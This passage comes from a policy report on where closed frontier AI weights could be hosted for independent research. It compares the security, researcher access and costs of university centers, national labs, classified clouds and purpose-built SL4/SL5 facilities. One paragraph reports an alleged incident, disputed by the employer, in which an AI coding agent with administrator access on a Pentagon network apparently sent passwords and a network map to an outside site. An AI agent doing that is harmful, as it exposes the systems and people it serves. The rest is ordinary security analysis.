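An invented example shows why both sides of this argument can sound right. Suppose a host has 1,000 users, and 100 of them are citizens of a hostile state. One in 1,000 of those citizens is a spy, compared with one in 10,000 of everyone else. Excluding the 100 would remove slightly more than half of the expected risk:

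(100 × 0.001) ÷ (100 × 0.001 + 900 × 0.0001) ≈ 53%

That is a substantial reduction, but each excluded person would have a 99.9% chance of being innocent, and the host would lose a tenth of its researchers. The benefit would also shrink if the hostile state then recruited among the other 900. The answer depends heavily on the real rates, which nobody knows.

Nationality is therefore more useful as a reason to look closely at people who would have dangerous access than as a general rule for users. A state attacker would gain the most by pressuring the few administrators who could copy the weights, and a host could fill perhaps 20 such jobs from a narrow pool of candidates without damaging research. If these jobs require government clearances, the host will mostly have to hire citizens anyway.

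Excluding a nationality adds much less security for remote researchers, who receive small results through a hardware egress limit, because the limit restricts a spy of any nationality. The host could approve these researchers individually, asking everyone the same questions about their project, funding and any duties to a foreign government. A researcher who wants to run unrestricted code in the room with the weights would need a closer investigation, including of whether a government could put pressure on their family.

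A host would still have to record citizenship to comply with export rules. It could also agree with the developer in advance on who applies for licenses and who decides whether a new order covers the host's users. With both in place, it could suspend the affected accounts within hours and keep the rest of the research running. It would need to protect the records, since a list of foreign researchers with access to a frontier model would help an intelligence service choose whom to approach.

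## Are classified labs and government clouds better hosts?

Weapons laboratories and classified government clouds have guards, networks with no connection to the internet, and very strict rules about staff and nationality. Some run closed frontier models today.

### The copy at Los Alamos

In January 2025 OpenAI agreed to install one of its o-series reasoning models on the Venado supercomputer at Los Alamos. OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* says the company planned to work with Microsoft on the installation. The weights arrived that May. Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*, published in April 2026, describes an OpenAI representative bringing them in locked metal briefcases with armed security. The official announcements leave out the delivery, so this detail depends on one reporter's account.

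The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA, 2025) announced on August 28, 2025, that Venado had moved to a classified network and was running OpenAI's models there. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) identified the model as o3. NNSA says only that the move happened "earlier this year," while Vox puts it in August and says scientists had first used the model for a wide range of research. If Vox is right, the weights were on Venado for about three months before it moved to the classified network. University researchers used Venado before the move, and Los Alamos mentions partnerships with the University of California and the University of Michigan. It is not publicly known whether any of them still had accounts when the weights arrived.

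The model's users today are researchers at Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia, the three weapons laboratories. They have black-box access, putting questions to the model from their desktop computers much as the public does with ChatGPT. Los Alamos officials would not let Vox's reporter try it. Nobody has publicly reported using the Venado copy to record activations or fine-tune the model, the kinds of work that would justify a research host.

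Venado, at Los Alamos, has 2,560 Nvidia Grace Hopper superchips, each with at least 96 gigabytes of GPU memory. A two-terabyte model would fit in 21 of them, with a few more for working space. But these GPUs are the same generation as the H100, which doesn't encrypt its memory even in confidential computing, so Los Alamos probably has to rely on clearances and guards to protect the weights from its own administrators and technicians.

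Venado shows that a developer will give closed weights to a government laboratory if the security is strict enough. It is much weaker evidence that the laboratory can keep state attackers out, because no one has published a security test of the system and a successful spy would not have disclosed the theft.

### What the laboratory partnerships have added

Most of the newer partnerships are part of the Genesis Mission, a federal program to speed up research by combining the laboratories' supercomputers and data with AI. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations* lists Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI among the partners. OpenAI also signed a memorandum with the department to explore further collaboration.

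By October 2026, 11 companies had committed $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits, including $200 million from OpenAI, according to FedScoop's *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits*. MeriTalk's *Energy GENESIS* counts 297 projects and more than 70 participating institutions. The commitments give many scientists access to closed models, but a credit normally pays for a service on the company's own machines, so the weights don't have to move. Venado appears to be the only US laboratory machine publicly documented as holding closed frontier weights.

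Moving Venado to the classified network also cut off scientific projects that were using it. Los Alamos plans two new machines, Mission for weapons research and Vision for less sensitive science, partly to make up for this. Vox expected them in the summer of 2026, but NNSA (2026) now expects full deployment in 2027 and 2028. Vision might suit outside researchers better than Venado does, though NNSA has not announced that Vision will hold a closed model.

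### How a classified cloud region works

A cloud company creates a classified region by building a copy of its service at separate sites. The copy has its own servers and internal network and no connection to the internet. Government users reach it through the government's secret networks. The company's operators at these sites need security clearances.

Software updates and model weights still have to enter the classified region. Staff check the files on an unclassified system, then send them through a one-way connection or carry them in on physical media. Before the region opens, a government official reviews evidence that it meets the required controls and signs an authorization accepting the remaining risk. This review has the same weakness as any other compliance assessment.

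The Defense Department sorts cloud systems by impact level. DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* (2026) explains that Impact Level 5 is the highest for controlled unclassified information, Level 6 covers classified data, and Level 7 covers top secret and other highly sensitive material.

Since 2022, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle have shared a Pentagon cloud contract that covers every level of classification. Closed models arrived in these clouds before they reached Venado. In May 2024, Bloomberg reported that Microsoft had put GPT-4 in an isolated cloud for US intelligence agencies. Anthropic's Claude later ran on classified networks as part of Maven, Palantir software that analysts use to organize intelligence.

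On May 1, 2026, the Pentagon announced agreements with the four cloud companies and with OpenAI, Nvidia, SpaceX and the developer Reflection to deploy AI on Level 6 and Level 7 networks. DefenseScoop could not establish whether all eight already had authorization. Vincent (2026) reports in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that Maven's users had newer versions of ChatGPT and xAI's Grok by September. The status of Google's Gemini is less certain, because Google's agreement doesn't show that the model is already running on a classified network.

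### Who controls a model in a government cloud?

The terms of these deployments suit soldiers and analysts better than scientists. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes a cloud service in which the company controls its safety filters and keeps its own cleared engineers and safety researchers involved. OpenAI also says it will not supply models without safety training or with their guardrails off, although safety researchers often need such versions. A host renting capacity in the same cloud would have to negotiate different terms or accept roughly the same access the developer already offers outside it.

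The government can also end the arrangement. Anthropic wanted its contract to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon insisted on terms allowing "all lawful purposes." The Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk, and the two went to court. On September 10 a senior Pentagon official said about 90% of the classified work had moved to other models. Ubirata Online's *Pentagon encerra uso de ferramentas de IA da Anthropic*, which relays a BBC report, says the Pentagon has since stopped using Anthropic's tools altogether. A researcher halfway through a study of Claude on those networks would have lost the model because of a contract dispute.

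In May, however, Breaking Defense (2026) noted reports that the National Security Agency was using Anthropic's Mythos despite the administration's attempted ban. An intelligence agency may be able to get an exception that a visiting academic probably could not.

Secure government systems can also lack tools that researchers normally have. One official told Vincent that GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for unclassified work, had no programming interface and did not let him build agents. He said he could do in 20 minutes at home what took four hours on government systems. Classified platforms may differ, but white-box research requires a system that researchers can program.

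### Does classified mean secure?

In July 2025 ProPublica reported that Microsoft had used engineers in China to help maintain Defense Department cloud systems for nearly a decade. The engineers had no direct access to the systems. They gave instructions to a "digital escort," an American with a security clearance, who entered the commands. Many escorts knew much less about the technology than the engineers they supervised, and one said they could not really tell whether the instructions were malicious.

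The systems held data at Impact Levels 4 and 5, which is sensitive but unclassified. ProPublica did not report that the foreign engineers supported classified regions, or that any of them had abused the arrangement. Microsoft stopped using China-based teams for the department's cloud within days. The case still shows that a provider can satisfy a rule about who types the commands while someone else decides what the commands do. The same problem can arise in a classified region if engineers elsewhere wrote the software and the cleared operators don't understand it well enough to spot a backdoor.

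Classified networks have also been breached directly. In 2008 a flash drive infected a US military laptop in the Middle East with a foreign intelligence service's malware, which spread through classified and unclassified networks. The Pentagon disclosed the attack two years later but has not confirmed whether the attackers got any secrets out. When a network has no outside connection, getting data out is harder than getting malware in.

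Employees have taken data out more easily. The CIA developed hacking tools on an isolated network, and in a 2017 review it estimated that an employee had taken between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes from it the year before. Users shared administrator passwords, and the network had no effective controls on copying files to removable drives. The CIA discovered the loss when WikiLeaks published some of the material. The reviewers wrote that if a foreign state had taken the data and not published it, the agency might still not know. A jury convicted Joshua Schulte, a former CIA programmer, over the leak in 2022.

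A thief might shrink a one-terabyte model to 125 gigabytes, which is less than even the lowest estimate of the data stolen from the CIA. Harold Martin, an NSA contractor, took material home for about two decades. When the FBI arrested him in 2016, agents seized at least 50 terabytes of data, though not all of it was secret. Both agencies required clearances and guarded their buildings. An isolated network also needs physical control of drives and ports, and Wen Ho Lee's copying at Los Alamos in the 1990s suggests that weapons laboratories have needed it too.

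Despite these cases, classified networks are harder to steal from than university clusters. At Oslo or Bath, a remote attacker could log in with a stolen key, whereas the people who took data from the CIA and NSA were insiders. Recruiting an insider or tampering with equipment is slower and riskier than using a stolen key, though it sometimes succeeds.

### The softer surroundings

CSIS argues that as weapons laboratories become harder to penetrate, attackers will turn to the companies and universities that work with them. Each new partner or cloud connection gives attackers another way to reach valuable data without breaking into the laboratory itself. Chinese hackers have already reached other targets this way, using stolen access keys and compromised cloud accounts. The CSIS analysis doesn't cite a case in which attackers stole weights through a laboratory's partner, but its argument is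 consistent with the known intrusions at the Energy Department, which mostly reached unclassified systems.

For a model at Los Alamos, the surroundings would include the computers where OpenAI prepared the briefcases, those where staff test software before taking it into the classified network, and any unclassified machine where researchers kept a fine-tuned copy. A developer could forbid researchers from keeping copies outside the classified network, but it would still have to protect updates while preparing them.

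IBTimes UK's *Accenture Contractor Allegedly Linked Personal Claude AI Agent to Pentagon System* summarizes an October 2026 WIRED report of an alleged security failure on a government network. A contractor reportedly connected a personal AI coding agent to a Pentagon system on an unclassified network. The agent allegedly had administrator access for about two months and appears to have sent passwords and a map of the network to an outside website. The contractor's employer, Accenture, says an independent investigation found the allegations to be without merit. There is no evidence that anyone reached a classified network, but a former NSA hacker warned that malicious code can behave normally on an unclassified system and act differently after someone transfers it to a classified one.

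CSIS also suggests that a nuclear laboratory might deter some thieves. An intruder looking for a commercial model there could appear to be spying on nuclear systems, and the United States might respond more harshly than it would to a theft from a company. That could deter a cautious government but would matter less to one that expected to remain undetected. The same misunderstanding could also turn an ordinary theft into a dangerous confrontation.

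### The four hosts compared

The security estimates below are based on how each kind of facility runs now. The estimate for classified clouds is the least certain, because little about them is public.

| | University center | Open-science laboratory | Classified laboratory | Classified cloud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest attacker class it plausibly resists | OC1; OC2 in an enclave | OC2 | OC3 | OC3 |
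| Accelerators | 4,000 GPUs on Horizon in Texas; 50 to 100 at a typical university | About 39,000 GPUs on Frontier | 2,560 GPUs on Venado | Unpublished |
| Who can do research there | Academics and students, including many foreigners | Academics from many countries, after review of foreign nationals | Cleared laboratory staff | Cleared officials and contractors |
| White-box access | Possible if the developer agrees | Possible if the developer agrees | Technically possible, but the reported use is chat | Unlikely under OpenAI's published terms |
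| Freedom to publish | High, subject to the developer's contract | High, subject to the developer's contract | Only after government review | Only after government review |
| Independence from the developer | Fairly high once it holds the weights | Fairly high once it holds the weights | Depends on an unpublished agreement | Low where the developer runs the service |
| Independence from the government | Highest of the four, despite reliance on grants | Limited, because the government owns the laboratory | Low | Low |

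A classified laboratory or cloud protects a file from a foreign state better than a university cluster does, but it doesn't clearly provide the protection that a competitive model needs against OC4 operations. It could do so only with additions such as a hardware limit on outbound data, some of which it might already have in secret.

### Who would be left to do the research?

The features that protect a classified host also exclude most of the outside researchers it would be built to serve. The clearance requirement alone rules out nearly all foreign academics and most American ones, including the students who do much of a research group's daily work. Scientists who qualify have to work without their usual tools and colleagues.

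Researchers who get access still have trouble publishing. Staff have to treat anything that comes off a classified machine as possibly classified until a reviewer clears it. That includes a chart of a model's activations, even though it contains no nuclear secrets. If a finding embarrassed an agency that relied on the model, researchers might also wonder whether secrecy was the real reason for a delay in the review.

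Some of this exclusion comes from classification rather than from security. An air gap, a search at the door and a limit on outgoing data work the same way on unclassified weights. A laboratory could keep the weights in an isolated, unclassified room on a guarded site and admit researchers after its own vetting. Those researchers would not have undergone clearance investigations, and the weapons laboratories would still have to exclude citizens of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Even so, many more scientists could take part than can on Venado's present network.

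### Would a small cleared group be enough?

Supporters of classified hosting might reply that the research doesn't need hundreds of people, because a few dozen cleared scientists could examine the model thoroughly and tell everyone else what they found.

JASON, a group of academic scientists with clearances, has advised the US government in roughly this way since 1960. Its members keep their university posts, study classified problems and publish unclassified versions of some reports. JASON shows that outsiders can do serious work inside the system without joining an agency permanently. But the group depends on government contracts. The Pentagon ended its main one in 2019, and JASON continued because NNSA took over as sponsor.

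There is also some precedent for studying AI this way. Anthropic says NNSA specialists tested whether Claude could reveal dangerous nuclear knowledge, then helped the company build a filter that separates worrying questions from harmless ones. The specialists provided a list of warning signs, so Anthropic didn't need the secrets behind them. A cleared group is the right choice for this kind of work because the test questions are sensitive.

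Such a group is less convincing as a substitute for open interpretability research, where progress depends on many people trying ideas that mostly fail. A few dozen people with similar training and one employer will try fewer ideas. OpenAI's cleared safety researchers may have the right skills, but they work for the developer whose claims an independent host is meant to check. Laboratory scientists would be more independent of OpenAI, though they work for a government that uses OpenAI's products.

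Cleared staff could instead run experiments that outsiders design. The US Census Bureau did something similar with one of its surveys. Researchers wrote their programs using artificial records that resembled the real ones, and the bureau's staff ran the programs on the confidential data. Outsiders could develop an experiment on an open model of similar design, then send it to the staff to run on the closed model.

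Suppose five cleared scientists each check and run four experiments a day. They could complete 5,000 runs in 250 working days. If a new project needs 50 runs before its method works, the host could support 100 projects a year, and each would take at least ten weeks at one run per working day. If researchers could do most of their development on the open model and needed only five runs inside, the same staff could support 1,000 projects a year and finish each in a week. The scheme would therefore suit established methods much better than exploratory research.

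Having cleared scientists run an outsider's code doesn't make it safe either. They would have to check it for hidden functions, and the host would need the same egress limit as if the outsider were in the room. But a foreign researcher could take part without a clearance, if the developer and government allowed the results to leave.

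## What would an upgrade cost, and how long would it take?

A university or open-science laboratory could also strengthen its own security, so that researchers without clearances could work on the model. It could choose among three projects, with prices that range from a few million dollars to tens of billions:

- An SL3 enclave would sit inside an existing center. It would have its own GPUs, storage and administrators but share the center's building, power and cooling.
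- An SL4 hall would be a separate room or building with an isolated network, hardware limits on outgoing data and its own guards.
- An SL5 site would be a facility that engineers design from the start to run models without letting the weights out.

RAND (2024) ties each level to existing government standards, which makes an upgrade easier to price. SL3 includes SP 800-171 and Level 3 of the Defense Department's CMMC program. SL4 adds FedRAMP High, the strictest baseline for unclassified federal cloud services, and SL5 adds protection equivalent to that for Top Secret intelligence. The host also has to pay for protections specific to weights. RAND warns that cost and effort rise significantly from one level to the next.

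SL3 may soon become easier to price. NIST (2026) listed a talk called "RAND SL3 Standard" on the agenda of a July workshop on AI data center security. With a detailed standard, contractors could bid on the same list of work.

### What comparable things cost

| Item | Price | Source and date |
|---|---|---|
| CMMC Level 2 certification, larger organization | About $118,000 per three-year cycle | Defense Department estimate, 2024 |
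| CMMC Level 3 measures, small organization | $2.7 million, then $490,000 a year | Defense Department estimate, 2024 |
| CMMC Level 3 measures, larger organization | $21.1 million, then $4.1 million a year | Defense Department estimate, 2024 |
| Room built to US intelligence standards | Roughly $350 to $1,000 per square foot | Builders' common estimates, early 2020s |
| Top Secret background investigation | Roughly $5,000 to $6,000 per person | US government charges, recent years |
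| Information security analyst | About $125,000 a year | US median pay, May 2024 |
| Security guard | About $38,000 a year | US median pay, May 2024 |
| One Nvidia Blackwell GPU | $30,000 to $40,000 | Nvidia's chief executive, March 2024 |
| Isambard-AI | £225 million | UK government funding, 2023 |
| Frontier | About $600 million | Contract, 2019 |
| Fugaku | About ¥130 billion, or $1.2 billion | Whole program, including development, to 2021 |

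The Level 2 price covers the assessment and its paperwork, but not the work of meeting the 110 requirements, which the department assumed contractors had already done. A university starting from an open cluster would have to pay for both, so the price understates its total cost.

The Level 3 estimates are the closest official guide to the cost of an SL3 enclave. They cover 24 extra requirements across a contractor's whole protected system, which may be larger than an enclave with one model. But the enclave also needs weight protections that CMMC doesn't include. A reasonable guess is $3 million to $20 million to set up the enclave and $500,000 to $4 million a year to run it, excluding GPUs. Even $20 million is less than a tenth of what the British government paid for Isambard-AI, so a large center could afford an enclave if it planned for one.

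### A budget for one model

A competitive model needs protection close to SL4, so this illustrative example covers the cost of an SL4 hall for a single model with a trillion weights. All the quantities and prices in it are assumptions.

The low case is a converted room in an existing building. It has 64 GPUs, enough to run two copies of the model at 32 GPUs each. The high case is a new building with 512 GPUs. Four running copies take 128 of them, and the other 384 are for fine-tuning the whole model. That can require about 16 bytes of memory per weight, or 16 terabytes, not counting activations.

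The price per GPU includes its share of the servers, cables and storage. Each GPU uses two kilowatts, including cooling, and electricity costs 10 cents per kilowatt-hour in the low case and 15 cents in the high case. Annual maintenance costs 10% of the price of the computers and network.

Guards and operators have to be present around the clock. A year has 8,760 hours and one employee works about 1,800 of them, so each post takes five people. The low case has two guards and two operators on duty at all times, which requires 20 people. It also has ten specialists who maintain the system, review visitors' code and check results. Each guard costs $100,000 a year, each operator $200,000 and each specialist $250,000, including benefits and overheads. The high case has twice as many posts and 40 specialists, and the annual costs per person rise to $130,000 for guards, $250,000 for operators and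 $350,000 for specialists.

| | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 64 at $50,000: $3.2 million | 512 at $70,000: $35.8 million |
| Building | 2,000 square feet at $1,500: $3 million | 10,000 square feet at $4,000: $40 million |
| Network, egress limiter and separate logging system | $1 million | $10 million |
| Design, accreditation and first round of testing | $3 million | $20 million |
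| Total to build | $10.2 million | $105.8 million |
| Staff, per year | 30 people: $5.5 million | 80 people: $21.6 million |
| Attack testing, per year | $1 million | $5 million |
| Electricity, per year | $0.1 million | $1.3 million |
| Maintenance, per year | $0.4 million | $4.6 million |
| Total per year | $7 million | $32.5 million |
| Total over five years | $45 million | $268 million |

The budget leaves out land, insurance, researchers' salaries and anything the developer charges for the model.

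Staff make up 61% of the five-year cost in the low case and 40% in the high case, and GPUs only 7% and 13%. A center that already owns suitable GPUs would therefore save little. The low case costs as much per year as the federal award for NAIRR's new operations center. It would take 30 people, compared with a little over 200 who run the whole Texas supercomputing center.

The low case might also fall short of SL4. Ten specialists would struggle to keep the system updated, review research code and investigate alarms, especially when some are on vacation. RAND expects testers at this level to have experience with intelligence agencies, and $1 million a year may not pay for many such testers. A university that can afford only the low case might end up with SL3 and parts of SL4.

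Sharing the hall would reduce the cost per model. If the low-case host held five models, each with its own 64 GPUs, and needed no extra space or staff, the five-year total would rise from $45 million to about $67 million, or $13 million per model. But a single break-in might expose the weights of several developers. That would give a foreign government more reason to make the host a top priority, and SL4 might no longer be enough.

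### RAND's design for an SL5 site

Another RAND study, *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026), proposes an SL5 facility that would only run finished models (inference). Leaving out training lets the designers remove many of the machines, programs and people that a thief could exploit.

The design divides the facility into partitions and connects them with data diodes, which let information flow in only one direction. A prompt could enter through one diode and the answer could leave through another. An intruder who smuggled in a malicious prompt couldn't pull data back out through the same diode. The outgoing diode could still carry stolen weights, so the machines that feed it have to restrict what they send.

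RAND wants engineers to formally verify the rules for messages between partitions, which means proving mathematically that the rules allow only what the designers intended. Ordinary testing checks only the cases that somebody thought to try. Formal proofs are practical only for small, simple systems, so RAND starts from what the facility has to do and includes only the features that job needs, down to the circuits.

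Comer (of RAND) and Young describe a similar exercise in *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (2026). They began with the losses they wanted to prevent, wrote out the steps of running a model, and aggressively removed steps and features. Their design was for a special-purpose data center with fixed software, no networking, tight control over what people bring in, and minimal on-site staff. It would run intermittently, and its users would have to accept delays.

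These restrictions would rule out much of the research that justifies a separate host:

- Fixed software prevents scientists from running experiments they have just written. The designers could build in a function that records activations, but a scientist who later wanted a different measurement might have to wait for engineers to redesign and verify the software.
- Fine-tuning would be impossible, because the facility would not do any training.
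- Delays would prevent the quick back-and-forth that interpretability researchers prefer.
- Visitors couldn't work beside the machines, so the facility could not double as a secure room for research.

Researchers could still submit batches of prompts, for instance to test a model for dangerous abilities or to repeat an experiment on a model the developer has retired. RAND recommends the design for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, but acknowledges that it is too limited for general use.

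RAND says such facilities can be built today with proven technology. In 2024 it concluded that SL5 was not yet possible, but it was then considering developers that also had to serve customers and keep improving their models. The newer claim concerns a much narrower facility. It also partly answers a question Thiergart raised in 2025, whether anyone could keep running models at SL5 at all. RAND still recommends detailed design and prototyping, so the claim is about the available components, not a finished building that testers have attacked.

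RAND's published summary gives neither a price nor a construction schedule. Nevo estimates that full-scale SL5 facilities would cost "tens of billions" of dollars, which is too much for a host with one model. He envisions government-owned sites that private partners would help operate, much as contractors run the national laboratories. He also proposes small pilot facilities that would run models but not train them. These are closer to what a research host needs, but he gives no price for them.

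An SL5 pilot would probably cost more than the high case for the SL4 hall, because it adds custom hardware, formal proofs and construction to intelligence standards. It is hard to estimate how much more without a detailed design. Engineers might spend tens of millions of dollars on the proofs and custom parts for the first site and reuse them at the next, so the first site's cost would be a poor guide to the cost of later ones.

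### Does a host need a new building?

The AI policy think tank IAPS interviewed or consulted 21 security experts for *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, which concludes that building security in from the start is simpler and cheaper than adding it later, and is sometimes the only way to get it. Comer and Young reached a similar view from their exercise, in which adding controls to a general-purpose system had "limited upside." SecurityWeek reports that Lava Labs, which analyzed the risks of AI data centers, also warns against modeling them on existing data centers.

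Some features required by Thiergart and colleagues' draft SL5 standard are hard to add later. Walls, floor and ceiling must form one continuous barrier, including around every pipe and air duct. Cables that carry the weights' network traffic out of the protected area need hardened, alarmed conduits, even when the traffic is encrypted. Guards must respond to an alarm within five minutes if protected material is outside approved safes. A campus machine room with shared ducts and a guard post across town might need so much rebuilding that a new room would cost less.

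A center can't easily fix security problems in computers it already owns either. If it didn't check the suppliers, it can inspect the machines for tampering, but it may miss a backdoor inside a chip. It also can't add memory protection that the chip designers left out. A host should therefore buy new hardware for the weights, even if it keeps the old building.

Still, many protections work well when added later. A center can install an egress limiter, build a separate management network, lock the racks and require two people for sensitive work. MIRI has also studied how to suppress side channels with equipment added to an existing data center. The cost of shielding depends mostly on the size of the room, so a small host would probably spend a larger share of its budget on it than a large data center would.

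A host that only has to prevent theft of the weights might also save money by skipping some of the SL5 draft's requirements. Thiergart and colleagues say the construction rules a host needs depend on whether it must also stop sabotage and protect research methods. It might not need soundproof walls, for example, because they protect spoken secrets rather than the weights.

The argument for designing security in early is persuasive, but it doesn't follow that a new building is cheaper than a new room in an old one. Existing sites already have electricity and cooling, which can take more than a year to obtain. For an SL4 hall, a sensible compromise is to build a sealed room with new computers inside an existing, guarded building. Before the government builds full-scale SL5 sites, Nevo wants it to study which of its own and industry's facilities it could convert. Conversion looks less promising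 at SL5, because the designers need control over almost everything.

### What money can't speed up

Estimates for reaching SL5 have always been in years. RAND wrote in 2024 that some measures might take years to put in place. Thiergart said in May 2025 that she wanted American developers to be able to reach SL5 within three years, and that the main construction and engineering needed to happen in one or two. The March 2026 draft standard sets a target of 2028 or 2029. Nevo's national sprint would take two to three years, so if the government began it in early 2027, it would finish between early 2029 and early 2030.

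These are goals set by people who want others to start quickly, and none is a forecast based on a completed SL5 site. Nevo's goal also depends on cooperation among several federal agencies. The SL5 Task Force's promise that a developer could switch to SL5 within six months assumes that the buildings, chips and staff are already prepared, so a university that started with an ordinary machine room would need much longer.

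Even an unlimited budget would not eliminate all of the delay. Transformers, switchgear, generators, cooling systems and GPUs often take more than a year to arrive, according to the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2025). A buyer may be able to pay to move up the queue, but manufacturers still need time to make the equipment.

Security clearances can take around eight months, and paying more doesn't necessarily speed up the investigation. Thiergart considers US clearance procedures too slow for the AI industry. A host that vets its own staff could move faster, but it wouldn't have access to the government's intelligence records.

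Chip features take the longest. Thiergart and colleagues warn that buyers have to talk to chipmakers while engineers are still planning the chip, because they can't influence the design afterward. A university that orders 64 GPUs has little bargaining power, so it would have to join a larger group of buyers or wait for features that bigger customers want. Waiting could also bring faster hardware. VentureBeat puts the inference speed of Nvidia's Rubin rack at 2.5 times that of a comparable Blackwell rack. But a faster chip with better encryption may still lack the protection against physical attack that SL5 requires.

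RAND's inference design might avoid part of this wait, because a facility that runs only fixed software and lets very few people in depends less on the chip to resist hostile programs and technicians.

A plausible schedule for an SL4 hall takes 27 months: six for design and contracts, 12 for equipment to arrive, three to install it, and six to test the defenses and fix the weaknesses found. Clearances would not delay the opening if the host started vetting during the design stage, but waiting until the hall was ready would add about eight months, for a total of almost three years.

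A model that was the best in the world when the design began would probably be well behind by then. The host should therefore build for a general size of model and choose the weights shortly before the enclave opens. RAND also advises organizations that have to climb several levels within a few years to start the slowest measures while they are still completing the easier levels. For a research center, that means ordering equipment and vetting staff before the enclave's rules and software are finished.

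### What researchers would lose

Some security measures slow research only a little. Nvidia claims in *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* that its confidential computing keeps 98% of normal performance. If that held for a host's work, the low-case hall would lose the equivalent of about one GPU out of 64 to encryption. This is a vendor's figure, and interpretability work might slow down more. Even so, the loss would be small compared with the time people spend waiting for approval.

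Suppose an open host had 200 researchers, and each ran ten versions of an experiment in an afternoon on 100 days a year. Together they would complete 200,000 runs a year. An SL4 hall might admit 50 researchers and take a day to review each program. If each researcher submitted one program every working day, or about 250 a year, they would complete 12,500 runs, about 6% as many.

Averaged over five years, the hall would cost $9 million a year in the low case and $54 million in the high case. With 50 researchers, that is about $180,000 or $1.1 million per researcher per year. Each approved run would cost more than $700 in the low case and about $4,300 in the high case.

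The same money could support a lot of research on open models. If GPUs rent for $3 an hour, $9 million would rent about 340 of them all year, more than five times as many as the low-case hall has. Renting is the better choice for questions that open models can answer. The secure hall is worth its cost only for questions about a particular closed model or about abilities that open models don't yet have.

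Counting runs exaggerates the loss in one respect, because scientists who had to wait a day for each approval would plan more carefully and put several versions into one submission. With ten versions per submission, the 50 researchers could test 125,000 versions a year, almost two-thirds of the open host's total. But they would have to choose all ten before seeing any results. The reviewers would also have ten times as many versions to check, with only ten specialists in the low case.
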